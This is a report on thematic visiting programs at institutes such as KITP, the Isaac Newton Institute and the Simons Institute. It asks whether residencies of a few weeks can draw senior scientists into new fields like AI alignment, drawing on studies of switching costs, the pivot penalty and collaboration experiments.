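# Thematic visiting programs as a way to draw senior scientists into new problems

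## How thematic visiting programs work

A thematic visiting program is a residential program, usually one to six months long, in which researchers from many institutions work in the same building on a chosen theme. Visitors keep their posts at home and stay for a few weeks or months. Physics, mathematics and theoretical computer science (the mathematical study of computation) all have institutes that mainly run such programs. More recently, organizers have tried the format for AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend, hoping that established scientists from older fields will take up the subject and stay with it. That is an ambitious goal for a stay of a few weeks, and it differs somewhat from the older institutes' aims.

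### Three institutes

The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) opened in 1979 at the University of California, Santa Barbara, as the Institute for Theoretical Physics. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded its launch and still provides most of its money. According to KITP's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the institute ran 13 programs and ten four-day conferences during the year and received 1,500 visitors in person. Programs normally last one to four months, and a participant usually stays three weeks or longer. The participant counts for the 13 programs add up to 772, so about half of the visitors came only for a conference. The smallest program drew 20 people, and the largest, a 14-week program called "What is Particle Theory?", drew 133.

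KITP's income was $6.15 million: $3.9 million from NSF, $2.1 million from three private foundations (Heising-Simons, Moore and Simons) and the rest from individual donors. It spent $4.8 million on programs, conferences and support staff, or $3,200 per visitor. The accounts don't separate programs from conferences, so the cost for someone who stays a month must be higher than this average.

The Isaac Newton Institute (INI) in Cambridge, England, dates from 1992 and does the same for mathematics. Its programs last four weeks, four months or six months. The institute's *Annual Report 2023-2024* gives unusually good numbers on how long people stay. The 821 program participants spent 27,035 days there, an average of 33 days each. Workshops, the one-week meetings inside and around the programs, drew 2,326 people, who stayed under five days on average. The institute spent £6.57 million out of an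 income of £7.10 million. Most of the income, £4.44 million, came from grants by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (a British public funder), the Simons Foundation and the Heilbronn Institute. The University of Cambridge contributed £540,000 and the building. Dividing all spending by all program and workshop days gives about £174 a day, or some £5,700 for an average program stay. This estimate is rough because the accounts also cover an arm of the institute that connects mathematicians with industry and government.

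The youngest of the three is the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, which started in 2012 at the University of California, Berkeley, with a single private gift of $60 million (Yang, 2012, *$60 million Simons Foundation grant to launch theory of computing institute*). It runs two programs a semester and several more in summer, with about 80 people in each (The Daily Californian, 2023, *A game changer*), or around 320 people a year before the summer programs. The founding gift lasted a decade. If the semester programs had absorbed all of it, each would have cost about $1.5 million, or nearly $19,000 per person. The summer programs took a share, so the real figure per program was probably lower unless other donors added much. The Simons Foundation committed $35.5 million for the second decade, through June 2032 (Computational Complexity, 2020, *Simons Institute Gets Another Decade*),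 and in 2023 a sister foundation gave $40 million more and offered to match another $25 million. The institute has since taken up AI safety, the wider field of preventing serious harm from AI.

NSF offers American mathematics institutes between $2.5 million and $6 million a year each (*Mathematical Sciences Research Institutes*, 2023), which is modest for national facilities. The funding is also insecure. The American Institute of Mathematics, which runs smaller and shorter gatherings, wrote in its newsletter AIM (2026) that NSF had renewed its grant for five years but cut the budget dramatically, even though reviewers had rated the proposal "Excellent" across the board.

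### From proposal to reunion

Scientists from outside the institute usually supply the idea for a program. At INI they send a proposal to a Scientific Steering Committee, which meets twice a year and considers programs that would run two or three years later. The committee's exchange with the proposers may span more than one meeting.

KITP takes proposals in two steps. *Submit a Program Pre-Proposal* asks for a title, three or four people willing to organize, and the names of about twenty scientists of the sort the program would invite. The names show the Advisory Board what kind of program it would be, and the proposers must not contact those scientists yet. If the board likes the idea, the proposers write a full proposal and count the colleagues who would be interested in staying three weeks or more. KITP publishes the questions its board tends to ask at this point. They include whether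 the organizers will "really show up," whether the time is ripe, whether the community is large enough to fill the program, and when that community last came to KITP and why it needs to return so soon.

The institutes recognize that two or three years is a long wait in a fast-moving subject. KITP also accepts proposals at any time for workshops of one to three weeks, which take place within six months. In *Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing is accepting new proposals*, Kannan (2026) announced a short intensive program as a new option, alongside the usual semester program, a full-year program and the summer clusters.

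KITP then sends invitations six to twelve months before the program starts. Its *Planning Timeline* tells organizers to invite at least 20 people in the first round, beginning with those who matter most and will stay longest (six weeks or more for most programs). About a month later, the organizers check who has accepted and invite a second round.

INI's program on the mathematics of movement, held from July to December 2023, shows what happens once people arrive. Ecologists who track animals and biologists who film cells use related mathematics to describe movement, but the two groups had exchanged few ideas. Six organizers, none from Cambridge, ran the program. Early on, they held a one-week summer school to introduce everyone to the problems of both fields. Two weeks later, the behavioral biologist Iain Couzin gave a distinguished lecture on the geometry of decision-making, followed directly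 by the first workshop, on collective behavior. A second workshop compared how animals and cells interact with their surroundings. A one-day meeting on epidemics brought in government health officials, and the last workshop covered a kind of movement that remains hard to model in either field.

Ninety-nine people took part for an average of six weeks each, so about two dozen were in residence on a typical day. People come and go throughout the program, and a visitor who arrives in October has missed the summer school.

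Organizers deliberately schedule little between the workshops. KITP allows no more than one or two formal talks a day so that visitors have time to talk to each other. It seems to keep to this: "What is Particle Theory?" had 107 talks in 14 weeks, about one and a half per working day. To encourage conversation, INI has put blackboards in the bathrooms. Freiberger (2022) explains in *Happy birthday Isaac Newton Institute!* that the format differs from an ordinary conference in its length and breadth, which give people time to get used to working together and develop an idea, and bring together specialists from different parts of a field.

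Some institutes reunite participants after a program ends. INI supports follow-on workshops, usually at least a year later. The Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) in Los Angeles holds reunions more systematically. According to IPAM's *Annual Progress Report for 2023* (2024), it typically invites the participants of each long program to two reunion conferences, the first a year and a half after the program ends and the second a year after that. In one week of June 2024, at a mountain conference center, one group was finishing its program, another was holding its first reunion, and a third was holding its last.

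### What a senior visitor gains and gives up

In this report, a senior researcher is a scientist with a permanent post and an established line of work. Postdocs and doctoral students are early-career researchers. The institutes' own criteria differ slightly. The Simons Institute's call for applications (Kannan, 2026) requires long-term visitors to be active in the field and past their postdoctoral years, while KITP invites anyone with a doctorate and takes graduate students by separate routes.

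Senior visitors mainly get time to work. Venkatesan Guruswami, then interim director of the Simons Institute, told The Daily Californian that the chance to work "with no other distraction" had been transformational for many researchers. Visitors also get to spend time with people who would otherwise be a flight away, and they can spend a month learning about a neighboring subject without resigning or winning a new grant.

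However, the length of the programs keeps some scientists away. KITP acknowledges that even people it would gladly admit often cannot come for several weeks. Experimentalists, who cannot easily leave a laboratory, make up 18% of its program participants, compared with 35% of the audience at its conferences. KITP houses its guests but generally does not pay for their travel or meals. Having children makes a visit harder still, and the institutes spend money to help families attend. KITP's residence housed 121 families in the year. Hélène Seroussi of Dartmouth College, who organized a program on polar climate with her husband, said it would have been very difficult for both of them to come without that support. INI also offers fellowships to people with caring responsibilities.

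So the people in the building are those who could get away, and that is the first of several filters.

### Deepening a field and bringing people in from another

The institutes describe their purpose in ambitious terms. KITP wants to be "the place" where new research begins and connections form across disciplines. CIM's *six-month INI research programme* (2023), a notice circulated by a Portuguese mathematics center, says that INI's six-month programs let a field "set the future research agenda" and build new communities. The founders of the Simons Institute wanted to carry the theory of computing into genetics, climate modeling, economics and health care. NSF comes closest to the idea of steering people when it writes that institutes help focus "some of the best mathematical minds" on important and timely problems.

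Descriptions of thematic visiting programs can refer to two different purposes. One is to deepen a field by gathering people who already work in it, so that they settle disputes, share methods and finish papers. The other is to bring in people from a different field. A program can achieve the first purpose very well without changing what any participant works on.

KITP's admission rules sensibly select people who can contribute to a program's theme, but they also favor those who already work on it or close to it. KITP tells applicants to choose the program that best matches their interests and research. The application form asks for their main research areas and up to three representative papers, which the organizers use to judge how much each person could contribute to the theme.

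Institutes that want to mix fields therefore tend to choose themes in which two communities both have expertise. The movement program combined ecology with cell biology, and another INI program that year combined number theory with black hole physics. KITP says it looks particularly for programs that unite communities that seldom meet. But these programs don't require anyone to change fields. A number theorist can contribute number theory for six weeks and then return to the same research. Alignment programs for outsiders have a harder task because they are meant for people whose three best papers are about something else.

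This is why it matters what one counts. Attendance is the easiest thing to count and the least informative. A *theme output* is a paper or other work on the program's theme that a visitor produces during or after the stay. An *agenda change* is a lasting shift in what a researcher mainly works on, visible in publications, grants or students at least two years after the stay. KITP's annual report contains a case that shows the gap. During "What is Particle Theory?", in early 2025, a visitor's talk and a long conversation afterwards led Nathaniel Craig, one of the organizers, to start work on the S-matrix bootstrap, an approach to particle collisions that most physicists had dropped after the 1960s. A paper from that work would be a theme output. Whether Craig's agenda has changed nobody can say before the spring of 2027 at the earliest. (Craig is on KITP's own faculty, too, and so could keep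 up the conversation without leaving home, which a visitor cannot.)

### Telling the program's effect from the guest list

Suppose 40 senior mathematicians attend an institute's four-month program on the mathematics of epidemics. Three years later, 12 of them work mainly on epidemics, and the director would like to tell the funders that the program drew 12 people into the field.

Some of the 12 had surely begun to drift toward epidemics already, and applied for that reason. Crediting the program with their move is an error called a *selection effect*, because they chose to come and would have made the change anyway. The director can correct for this with a *comparison group* of similar researchers who did not take part, whose later work shows what the participants would have done without the program. If the director finds 40 mathematicians of the same age, field and publication record who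 never applied, and 4 of them now work on epidemics, the program's apparent effect falls from 12 people to 8.

Even the estimate of 8 is suspect, because the two groups match on paper but only one wanted to spend a month on epidemics, a difference that publication records don't show. Suppose instead that the organizers had invited 80 people, the housing office had randomly assigned half to an early session and half to a late one, and a burst pipe had closed the residence before the late session began. The 40 who lost their places would have been as keen as the 40 who came. This is a *natural experiment*, an accident or rule that decides who meets whom independently of their wishes. If 10 of the 40 who lost their places work on epidemics three years later anyway, the estimate of how many people the program drew into the field falls to about 2, which could easily be chance in groups this small.

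Institutes normally choose participants for their fit with the theme rather than at random, so a fair comparison with people who did not attend has to hold that fit constant. NSF requires the mathematics institutes it funds to evaluate themselves and asks applicants to propose suitable measures. KITP reports two new collaborations per program participant, but this figure covers only people who came and does not distinguish a new subject from a new co-author on the old one. IPAM holds a second reunion two and a half years after a program, which happens to be just late enough to detect a change in participants' research agendas, but the people who attend are those who still care enough about the theme to come back.

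## Why senior researchers rarely change problems and what a visit could alter

Most established scientists work on roughly the same problems from one year to the next, partly because they like them and partly because their *switching cost* is high. This is what a researcher gives up by moving to a new problem: the time it takes to learn, the papers they would have written meanwhile, and the part of their reputation that doesn't carry over. To change someone's agenda, a visiting program has to reduce this cost or offer something worth more.

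### The price of a small change in direction

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research through open competitions, in which scientists propose more or less what they like, and through calls with money set aside for a stated topic. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to draw scientists away from their current work.

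Myers compared each call with each scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that scores two documents as similar when both make heavy use of the same rare topics. About 140,000 scientists could have applied, which gave 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call. Only about 11,000 of these pairs, or one in 1,800, led to an application. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying rose with similarity and with the money on offer. The model includes the number of competitors each scientist would expect, because more money also attracts more competitors. Comparing the two effects shows how much more money a call must offer to offset a given drop in similarity.

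Moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the working paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). One standard deviation is a small change of topic. Myers illustrates it with a trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys and three possible next projects, spaced at equal distances. The nearest is a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species, the next is a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys, and the furthest is a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. Myers estimates that the Zika researcher would want four times the expected funding to choose the DNA vaccine project over the dengue trial. A number theorist who takes up AI alignment makes a much larger change of topic.

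Similarity also matters far more at the top of the scale than in the middle. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that being in the most similar 1% of scientists has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. So a call on a new topic mainly draws people whose work was already close to it.

These estimates probably overstate the cost for mathematicians and other theorists. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, and theorists have nothing comparable to replace. NIH staff also told Myers that they use the calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, often subjects that scientists have neglected. Some of the extra money may therefore compensate scientists for working on an unattractive topic rather than for moving to a distant one. Congress also influences the calls and may favor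 promising subjects, which would bias the estimates downward. Finally, applying for a grant is a much smaller step than changing a research agenda.

Even if the figure were much smaller, a visiting program could not afford to pay researchers to change problems. The Simons Institute's founding gift would have covered nearly $19,000 per person, and at that rate $1 million pays for about 50 visitors. If a stay of a few weeks does lead people to change problems, it must do so mostly by making the change easier or the new problem seem more attractive.

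Myers found that the targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, whose extra output may still be worth more than the added expense.

### The pivot penalty

Myers measured what scientists want in return for moving to new problems, and Ryan Hill, Yian Yin, Carolyn Stein and colleagues measured how their work fares afterward in *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025). They compared the journals that a paper cites with those its author had cited over the previous three years. The resulting score runs from zero, when the author cites the same journals in the same proportions, to one, when the journals are entirely different.

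Across millions of papers and patents, impact fell steeply as researchers and inventors moved further from their earlier work. Among papers closest to that earlier work, 7.4% were in the most cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest away. This "pivot penalty" has grown over five decades and appears in nearly every field.

The raw comparison can't show that moving caused the drop. Researchers whose old line of work has stalled may be the most likely to move, and their next paper might have done badly in any area. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied shocks that pushed researchers out of an area or pulled them into one, including the COVID-19 pandemic, and again found large penalties. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version was impressed by the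 data but less sure of the interpretation. The reviewer suggested that the timing of rewards or changing journal preferences could explain part of the pattern, questioned measuring distance by journal rather than field, and thought the benefits of pivoting were underexplored.

Citations measure how other scientists receive a paper. A funder who wants more people working on a neglected problem may reasonably accept a few poorly cited papers, but the researcher may not, because those papers hurt their reputation.

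### Topics spread between collaborators

When researchers do start on a new topic, who they already work with helps predict which one. In *Collaboration and topic switches in science*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) followed 20 topics in physics, computer science, and biology and medicine, including dark matter, cryptography and chemotherapy. They used data from 1990 to 2022 in OpenAlex, a public database of scientific papers.

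For each topic, the researchers took a span of years and identified the "active" authors, who had published on it. They then found those authors' coauthors who had never published on the topic, and counted how many of these inactive coauthors did so during the next span of equal length.

An author's chance of publishing a first paper on a topic rose with the number of contacts, counting repeated work with the same person each time. The increase from no contacts to one was large, and most of the remaining increase came with the next few. Even so, for every topic, fewer than a quarter of authors with ten or more contacts took it up.

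In most of the topics, contacts also reinforced one another, so the chance of switching rose faster with each added contact than it would have if contacts acted independently. For example, if one contact gives a 2% chance of switching, three independent contacts would give just under 6%. Fluid dynamics and statistical physics were exceptions, perhaps because they are so broad.

Venturini and colleagues found that, in all 20 topics they studied, people who had worked with the most prolific tenth of a topic's authors were more likely to switch to it than people who had worked with the least prolific tenth. The first group was also more likely to write their first paper on the topic with that same coauthor. But prolific authors who usually wrote with many people at once had less apparent influence on each of them. If the same is true of visits, a month's work with two people may influence a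 visitor more than a month in a crowd of 130.

Shared tastes could produce much of the same pattern as collaborators persuading one another to change problems. Imagine two statisticians who both enjoy problems about rare events and write a paper together on earthquakes. One begins working on gravitational waves, and two years later so does the other. The first may have persuaded the second, or their shared interest in rare events may have led each of them to gravitational waves separately, one sooner than the other. A database of papers would contain the same records in either case.

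Shared tastes could also explain why researchers with more contacts in a subject are more likely to switch to it, since someone with five coauthors in a subject probably has interests closer to it than someone with one. Shared tastes might even explain part of the effect of prolific authors, if people at the center of a subject tend to choose coauthors whose interests are already close to it. Venturini and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out this kind of selection.

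The study has two further limits as evidence about senior visitors. It doesn't separate senior authors from students, and a student whose adviser assigns a new topic has hardly chosen it freely. It also counts a single paper as a switch, which in this report's terms is closer to a theme output than to an agenda change.

### When moving is worth it

A simple rule ties these findings together. A researcher moves if the expected value of the new problem, minus the switching cost, exceeds the value of staying:

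E(V_new) − C > V_stay

Suppose a complexity theorist has ten working years left and measures everything in good papers. Staying in their current field will yield 10. The new field would yield 20 if they found a question that suited their skills, and nothing otherwise. They put the chance of finding one at 60%, so moving would yield an expected 12. But they would lose 3 papers to learning the field, 1 to finding collaborators, and 1 to starting without a reputation. That leaves 7, so the theorist stays, even though they believe the new field is better.

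A visit could change four terms in this calculation.

- **Knowledge of good open questions.** An outsider who reads a field's papers sees the solved problems, and often can't tell which of the unsolved ones are both important and within reach. People who work there can say. This raises the chance of finding a suitable question.
- **Learning cost.** A month of tutorials and questions across a table can replace a longer period of reading alone.
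- **Access to collaborators.** The visitor meets people who know the field and can find out cheaply whether they work well together. (A Harvard experiment on how scientists find collaborators and a study of scientists who change institutions bear on this term.)
- **Standing of the topic.** If respected colleagues take the subject seriously, working on it costs less reputation. Gatekeepers can have the opposite effect. Myers cites research on the untimely deaths of scientists, after which people from neighboring fields moved in.

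Suppose the visit raises the chance of finding a good question to 70% and lowers the deductions for learning, collaborators and standing to 2, 0.5 and 0.75. Moving is then worth 10.75, so the theorist should move. No single change would have been enough, since the higher chance of a good question alone would have brought the value to 9, and the three lower deductions together would have brought it to 8.75.

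| | Before the visit | Last day of the visit | At home, contacts lapse | At home, one collaboration continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the new problem | 12 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Learning cost | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Cost of finding collaborators | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cost in reputation | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Net value of moving | 7 | 10.75 | 9.75 | 10.25 |
| Value of staying | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

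### After the visitor goes home

The last two columns show why enthusiasm at the end of a program is weak evidence. The theorist keeps what they learned during the visit, but teaching and committees resume, so the remaining learning takes longer and the theorist gives up 2.5 papers to finish it instead of 2. Nobody in the home department works on the new problem. If the new contacts also lapse, the value of moving drops to 9.75 and the theorist goes back to complexity theory. If one collaborator keeps in touch, the value stays at 10.25.

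Half a paper determines the choice because of the numbers used, but the direction of the prediction doesn't depend on them. Agenda changes should be more common among visitors who leave with a working collaboration, or who have a colleague or student at home to talk to. They should also be more common among people whose earlier work was close to the theme, since they have less to learn. Follow-up meetings should help if they keep collaborations going.

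The rule treats a move as all or nothing, but researchers can give a new problem one day a week. They give up far less that way, especially during a visit, when their time is already free. A complexity theorist whose host supplies the question can write one paper on alignment using tools they already have, and give up almost nothing. Programs should therefore produce far more outputs on their theme than changes in research agenda, and those outputs should be concentrated in the first year or two after a program.

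Several findings would count against this account. If visitors from distant fields stayed with the theme as often as those from neighboring ones, distance would matter much less than Myers's estimates suggest. If visitors whose new collaborations had ended stayed with it just as often as the rest, access to collaborators would have little effect. If equally keen researchers who received a free month at home moved to the theme just as often, free time alone would explain the visit's effect. If visitors moved no more often than a fair comparison group, switching costs could still explain why researchers rarely change problems, but the result would suggest that visits don't lower those costs enough to matter.

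The theory does need predictions made in advance. With four adjustable terms, anyone can explain almost any outcome afterwards.

### Does tenure make up for age?

Under this rule, seniority makes switching less worthwhile in two ways. Established researchers usually have more to leave behind, including a reputation, grants, students in the middle of their theses, and a well-practiced sense of which problems in the old field will work out. They also have less time to benefit from the move. If the invented theorist had five working years left instead of ten, the new problem would be worth 7 on the last day of the visit and staying would be worth 5, but the switching cost would still be 3.25. Moving would then yield 3.75, less than staying, so the theorist would stay after the same visit that led the younger colleague to move.

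A tenured professor can survive a bad year, but someone awaiting a tenure decision could lose their job for publishing three fewer papers.

A survey experiment gives some evidence that job security helps. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked research-active professors at major American research institutions to imagine receiving a grant, and randomly varied its size and length. The professors then chose how the grant would change their work. The options included riskier projects and projects less related to their current work. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure.

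The effect was small, though. A realistic increase of 15 to 30% in a grant's size or length shifted the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Larger grants also shifted people toward expanding their existing work rather than exploring. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to have it last a year longer, so more time to spend the money was not their main need. A visit may free them from teaching, which a longer grant doesn't do. The grants were also hypothetical, and a riskier project can still be in the same field.

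Real grants may do more to change scientists' direction. Myers and Tham cite a comparison of leading biomedical scientists, in which those funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute were more likely to change direction than those funded by NIH. The institute's grants are larger and longer and carry fewer conditions, but it is hard to tell which of these features mattered or how far the result would apply to other scientists.

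The NIH applications provide a more direct, though crude, check on whether older scientists ignore targeted funding calls. In his analysis of grant productivity, Myers reports that new investigators made up 26% of applicants in the open competitions and about 20% in the targeted ones. The average applicant in each group had won a first major NIH grant in about the same year. So established scientists do apply to work on topics that someone else has chosen, at least when the topic is close to their existing work. Hill and colleagues found the pivot penalty at every career stage, which suggests that tenure limits the damage a poorly received paper does to a scientist's career but doesn't make such a paper less likely.

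## Experiments and natural experiments on bringing researchers together

A visit could make it easier for scientists to switch subjects by introducing them to collaborators in a new one. Venturini and colleagues couldn't separate this effect from that of shared interests, but a study can if chance decides who meets whom. One study relied on a random number generator for this chance variation, and another relied on the effects of a hurricane.

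### Ninety minutes at Harvard

In the winter of 2011–12, Harvard offered its life scientists up to $800,000 for new medical uses of imaging techniques such as MRI. Every application needed at least one member who had attended one of three identical evening symposia. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues used this requirement to run the experiment reported in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. They randomly assigned the 402 participants to breakout rooms of about 30 to 40 people, with four rooms a night. For 45 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Applications were due five weeks later. The researchers compared pairs who had shared a room with pairs who had come on the same night but sat in different rooms.

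Sharing a room raised a pair's chance of applying together by 75%, from 0.16% to 0.28%, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 112%. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, and about 11 would have done so anyway. That leaves roughly eight extra pairs, or one new collaborator for every 25 participants. KITP's figure of two new collaborators per participant is 50 times as high, but its visitors have weeks rather than 90 minutes, and the figure has no comparison group.

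The effect came entirely from pairs in the same clinical area, such as two neurologists. Eleven of the 19 same-room pairs shared an area, compared with 9 of the 33 pairs from different rooms. People from different areas applied together at the same rate, about 0.14%, whether or not they had shared a room. Boudreau and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that similar people may find it easier to turn a conversation into a project, and that moving between clinical areas may be so difficult that even an interesting conversation with an outsider doesn't produce one.

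This is discouraging for a program that hopes to bring in people from another field, since its most important introductions are between people who work on different things. But it may also be the best argument for a long stay. A neurologist and an oncologist may need a month to discover that they should work together, which two neurologists can do in ten minutes. An evening symposium is too short to test whether a month would be enough.

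The effect of sharing a room was only about 1% as large as the difference between pairs who had published together before and pairs who had not. Two thirds of the applications included only one symposium participant, who had found partners elsewhere.

### The same scientists six years later

Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, followed 306 of the participants through their publications from 2013 to 2018. These scientists had worn electronic badges that recorded who stood face to face with whom for at least a minute. People choose whom to talk to even within a room, so the researchers used the random room assignments to isolate conversations that happened by chance. (Economists call this an instrumental variable.)

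Across all 15,817 pairs, sharing a room had no detectable average effect on joint papers, citations or the spread of topics. The results for particular kinds of pairs are more interesting.

Lane and colleagues measured topics using the standard keywords that the US National Library of Medicine attaches to papers. They counted a keyword as transferred if one scientist had used it before the symposium and the other used it only afterwards. Among pairs who already had between 3 and 11 keywords in common, a conversation raised the share of transferred keywords from 4.1% to 7.7%. Pairs with fewer or more keywords in common showed no clear gain. The increase amounts to about six new keywords per scientist over six years, or roughly the number attached to one paper. That is a good result for one evening, but much smaller than a change in research agenda.

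The results for joint papers are harder to interpret. Pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped wrote about 1.2 more papers together if they had talked, while pairs in the same area wrote about one fewer. In the grant applications, by contrast, people in the same area benefited most. Lane and colleagues argue that a close deadline favors similar partners, whereas over several years people look for someone whose knowledge complements theirs. This may be right, but only about 300 pairs had partly overlapping areas, some 80 of those had shared a room, and the confidence interval for their gain includes zero.

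In the follow-up, 21% of same-room pairs published in specialist imaging journals, compared with 6% of different-room pairs, which hints at an effect on research direction. The reported test statistics imply that this comparison uses about 60 cases, not all 15,817 pairs, so it probably covers only pairs who went on to publish together. Everyone in the experiment had also attended a symposium on imaging and could apply for the same imaging money. Random assignment changed whom they met there, not whether they attended, so it can't show whether attending drew them into imaging.

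### The meeting that a hurricane cancelled

Measuring the effect of attending a conference requires people who planned to attend but couldn't. The American Political Science Association canceled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans with less than 48 hours' notice as Hurricane Isaac approached. It had already published the full program, which Campos, Leon and McQuillin used in *Lost in the Storm* to identify everyone who was due to attend.

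They compared these people with participants in the association's three previous meetings, and then with participants in a similar Midwest meeting that took place as planned every year. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in another over the same period, so that anything affecting both groups cancels out. The data cover 17,467 academics. The outcome was whether a participant later wrote a new paper with someone else on the same program, excluding papers that appeared too soon to have begun at the meeting.

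Normally about 16% of participants collaborated with another participant. Cancelling the conference lowered that figure by 2.4 percentage points, or about a sixth, which is roughly 100 of the 4,203 people on the program. The loss was clear only for collaborations between people at different institutions, since colleagues in the same department can meet without a conference.

Campos and colleagues found no detectable fall in the total number of papers these researchers published. The estimates suggest, but do not prove, that some of them wrote with other people instead. Meetings may therefore affect whom researchers work with more than how much they publish.

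The study did not directly measure whether the meeting also changed what participants worked on. But the program sorted papers into themes, and the chance of writing with someone from one's own theme fell by about half. That would suggest that conferences mostly connect people who already share a subject, as the Harvard symposium did. The result is fragile, because among participants who would certainly have attended in person, the fall was half as large and could have been due to chance.

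A meeting can also spread ideas without creating any collaboration. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2020), a companion study of 29,142 papers, estimated that presenting a paper at the meeting raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. Citing a paper takes almost no effort, so a citation is an early and weak sign of interest in a subject.

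### A week at a remote site

The Gordon Research Conferences are closer to a thematic visiting program. At each one, 80 to 150 scientists spend a week at a remote site discussing a single topic, with afternoons free for informal activities. Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, digitized the attendance lists of 15 biology conferences from 1992 to 1995. They matched the 1,254 attendees with scientists who had not attended but had similar keywords, experience, publications and citations.

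Going to the conference increased later collaborations with attendees by 9.4% among people who had never co-authored with another attendee, and by 19.5% among those who already had a co-author there. As in political science, the total number of collaborations barely changed.

These scientists attended by choice, and people who apply to a conference may already be looking for partners. Chai and Freeman tried to remove this selection effect by replacing actual attendance with attendance predicted from each scientist's distance from the venue, career stage and similarity to the typical attendee. The correction reduced their estimated increase for people with no earlier ties from 10.5 times to 9.4%. This gap is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons of people who attended with people who didn't.

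The correction works only if career stage, for example, affects collaboration with other attendees solely by making people more or less likely to attend. But older scientists may also differ from younger ones in how readily they take on new collaborators anywhere. Among attendees, Chai and Freeman found that those with ten years' experience or less were 64% more likely than the others to form collaborations there.

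They also measured how many keywords in attendees' later papers matched the most common keywords of the conference. The number of matches did not differ significantly by career stage, but it was higher for attendees whose research was already typical of the conference. The comparison leaves out people who did not attend, so it doesn't estimate how much the conference shifted attendees' research towards its theme.

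The researchers also interviewed 18 life scientists. A British molecular biologist described having a theory but no confidence in it until a speaker from Harvard talked about something "utterly different," which made the theory seem worth a few experiments. A conversation or a talk can start new work, but this example doesn't show how often that work becomes a scientist's main subject.

A 90-minute meeting raised collaboration by 75%, a four-day meeting by about 18%, and a week by 9 to 20%. The Harvard figure is for a single pair of people and starts from a tiny base, while the political scientists could collaborate with any of several thousand participants, so these results don't show that shorter meetings work better. No study here varied the length of contact while holding the rest constant, so we can only guess what a month adds to a week.

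### Longer absences and the colleagues who stay behind

NSF borrows academics, whom it calls rotators, from their universities, typically for one or two years, to run its reviews of grant proposals. In *Learning by Seconding*, Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein studied what happens to a rotator's colleagues after the rotator returns. They used difference-in-differences to compare scientists in the rotator's department with matched scientists in similar departments that had no rotator. None of the scientists in either group had won NSF money in the previous five years.

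Over the next five years, the rotators' colleagues each raised about $138,000 more from NSF than the comparison group. The increase came mostly in the second and third years, which fits what rotators said in interviews about helping colleagues prepare proposals. The rotators passed on three kinds of knowledge: which areas had money available, how to make a proposal appeal to reviewers, and how the process worked. Only the first would lead anyone to a new topic. Because the study measured dollars, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing topic and how much from better proposals on the old one.

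Even so, this is evidence that a visit can affect people who never left home. A mathematician who returns from a program with an open problem might interest a colleague in it, and that effect would not appear in a count of visitors' own papers. But rotators return with inside knowledge of a large funder, which is more useful to most colleagues than an open problem. Rotators also had more influence on colleagues whose research overlapped with theirs, and their influence increased with the time they had worked at the university.

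Kolympiris and colleagues also report that rotators published 8.6 papers on average in the five years before leaving, while the rotators' colleagues published 23.2. Before that, the rotators had published slightly more. They may have already turned to other duties, or their research may have stalled, so that they had less to lose by leaving it for a while. If visiting programs attract senior scientists at a similar point in their careers, some of those who later change subject would have done so without a visit.

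The Swiss National Science Foundation pays for researchers to spend time abroad. In *International Mobility and Research Careers*, Baruffaldi, Marino and Visentin (2017) studied how this funding affects the researchers who travel, using a regression discontinuity design with 946 applicants. The design compares applicants just above a funding cutoff with those just below it, who should be nearly identical apart from the grant.

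In the study by Baruffaldi and colleagues, successful applicants were 54% more likely than unsuccessful ones to be abroad in the first year and 18% more likely in the fifth, when the difference was only weakly significant. They gained more new co-authors, but they did not publish more papers, were no more likely to become professors, and may have received slightly fewer citations. The conference studies similarly found that travel brought new partners without a measurable rise in output, although those absences were shorter. The results do not show whether travel changes research topics, and the applicants, who were still hoping for a professorship, were at an earlier career stage than the senior scientists whom alignment programs are meant to attract.

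### When a new collaborator narrows the agenda

Evidence from Colombia and Brazil suggests that a new co-author is not in itself a sign of a new research direction. *Local Gains from Global Minds* (Ito, Chavarro and colleagues, 2025) studied scientists who had trained and worked in their home country and then published for the first time with a compatriot who had taken a doctorate abroad or worked there for more than a year. It matched them with scientists who had similar records but no such co-author, and compared the two groups before and after the first joint paper.

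The scientists with an internationally mobile co-author later published 20 to 30% more, but they moved into fewer new topics. Papers in which at least three quarters of the topics were new to the scientist made up a smaller share of their work than of the comparison group's, by 18 percentage points in Colombia and 23 in Brazil. A second measure, adapted from the study of the pivot penalty, gave results in the same direction, though less clearly in Colombia.

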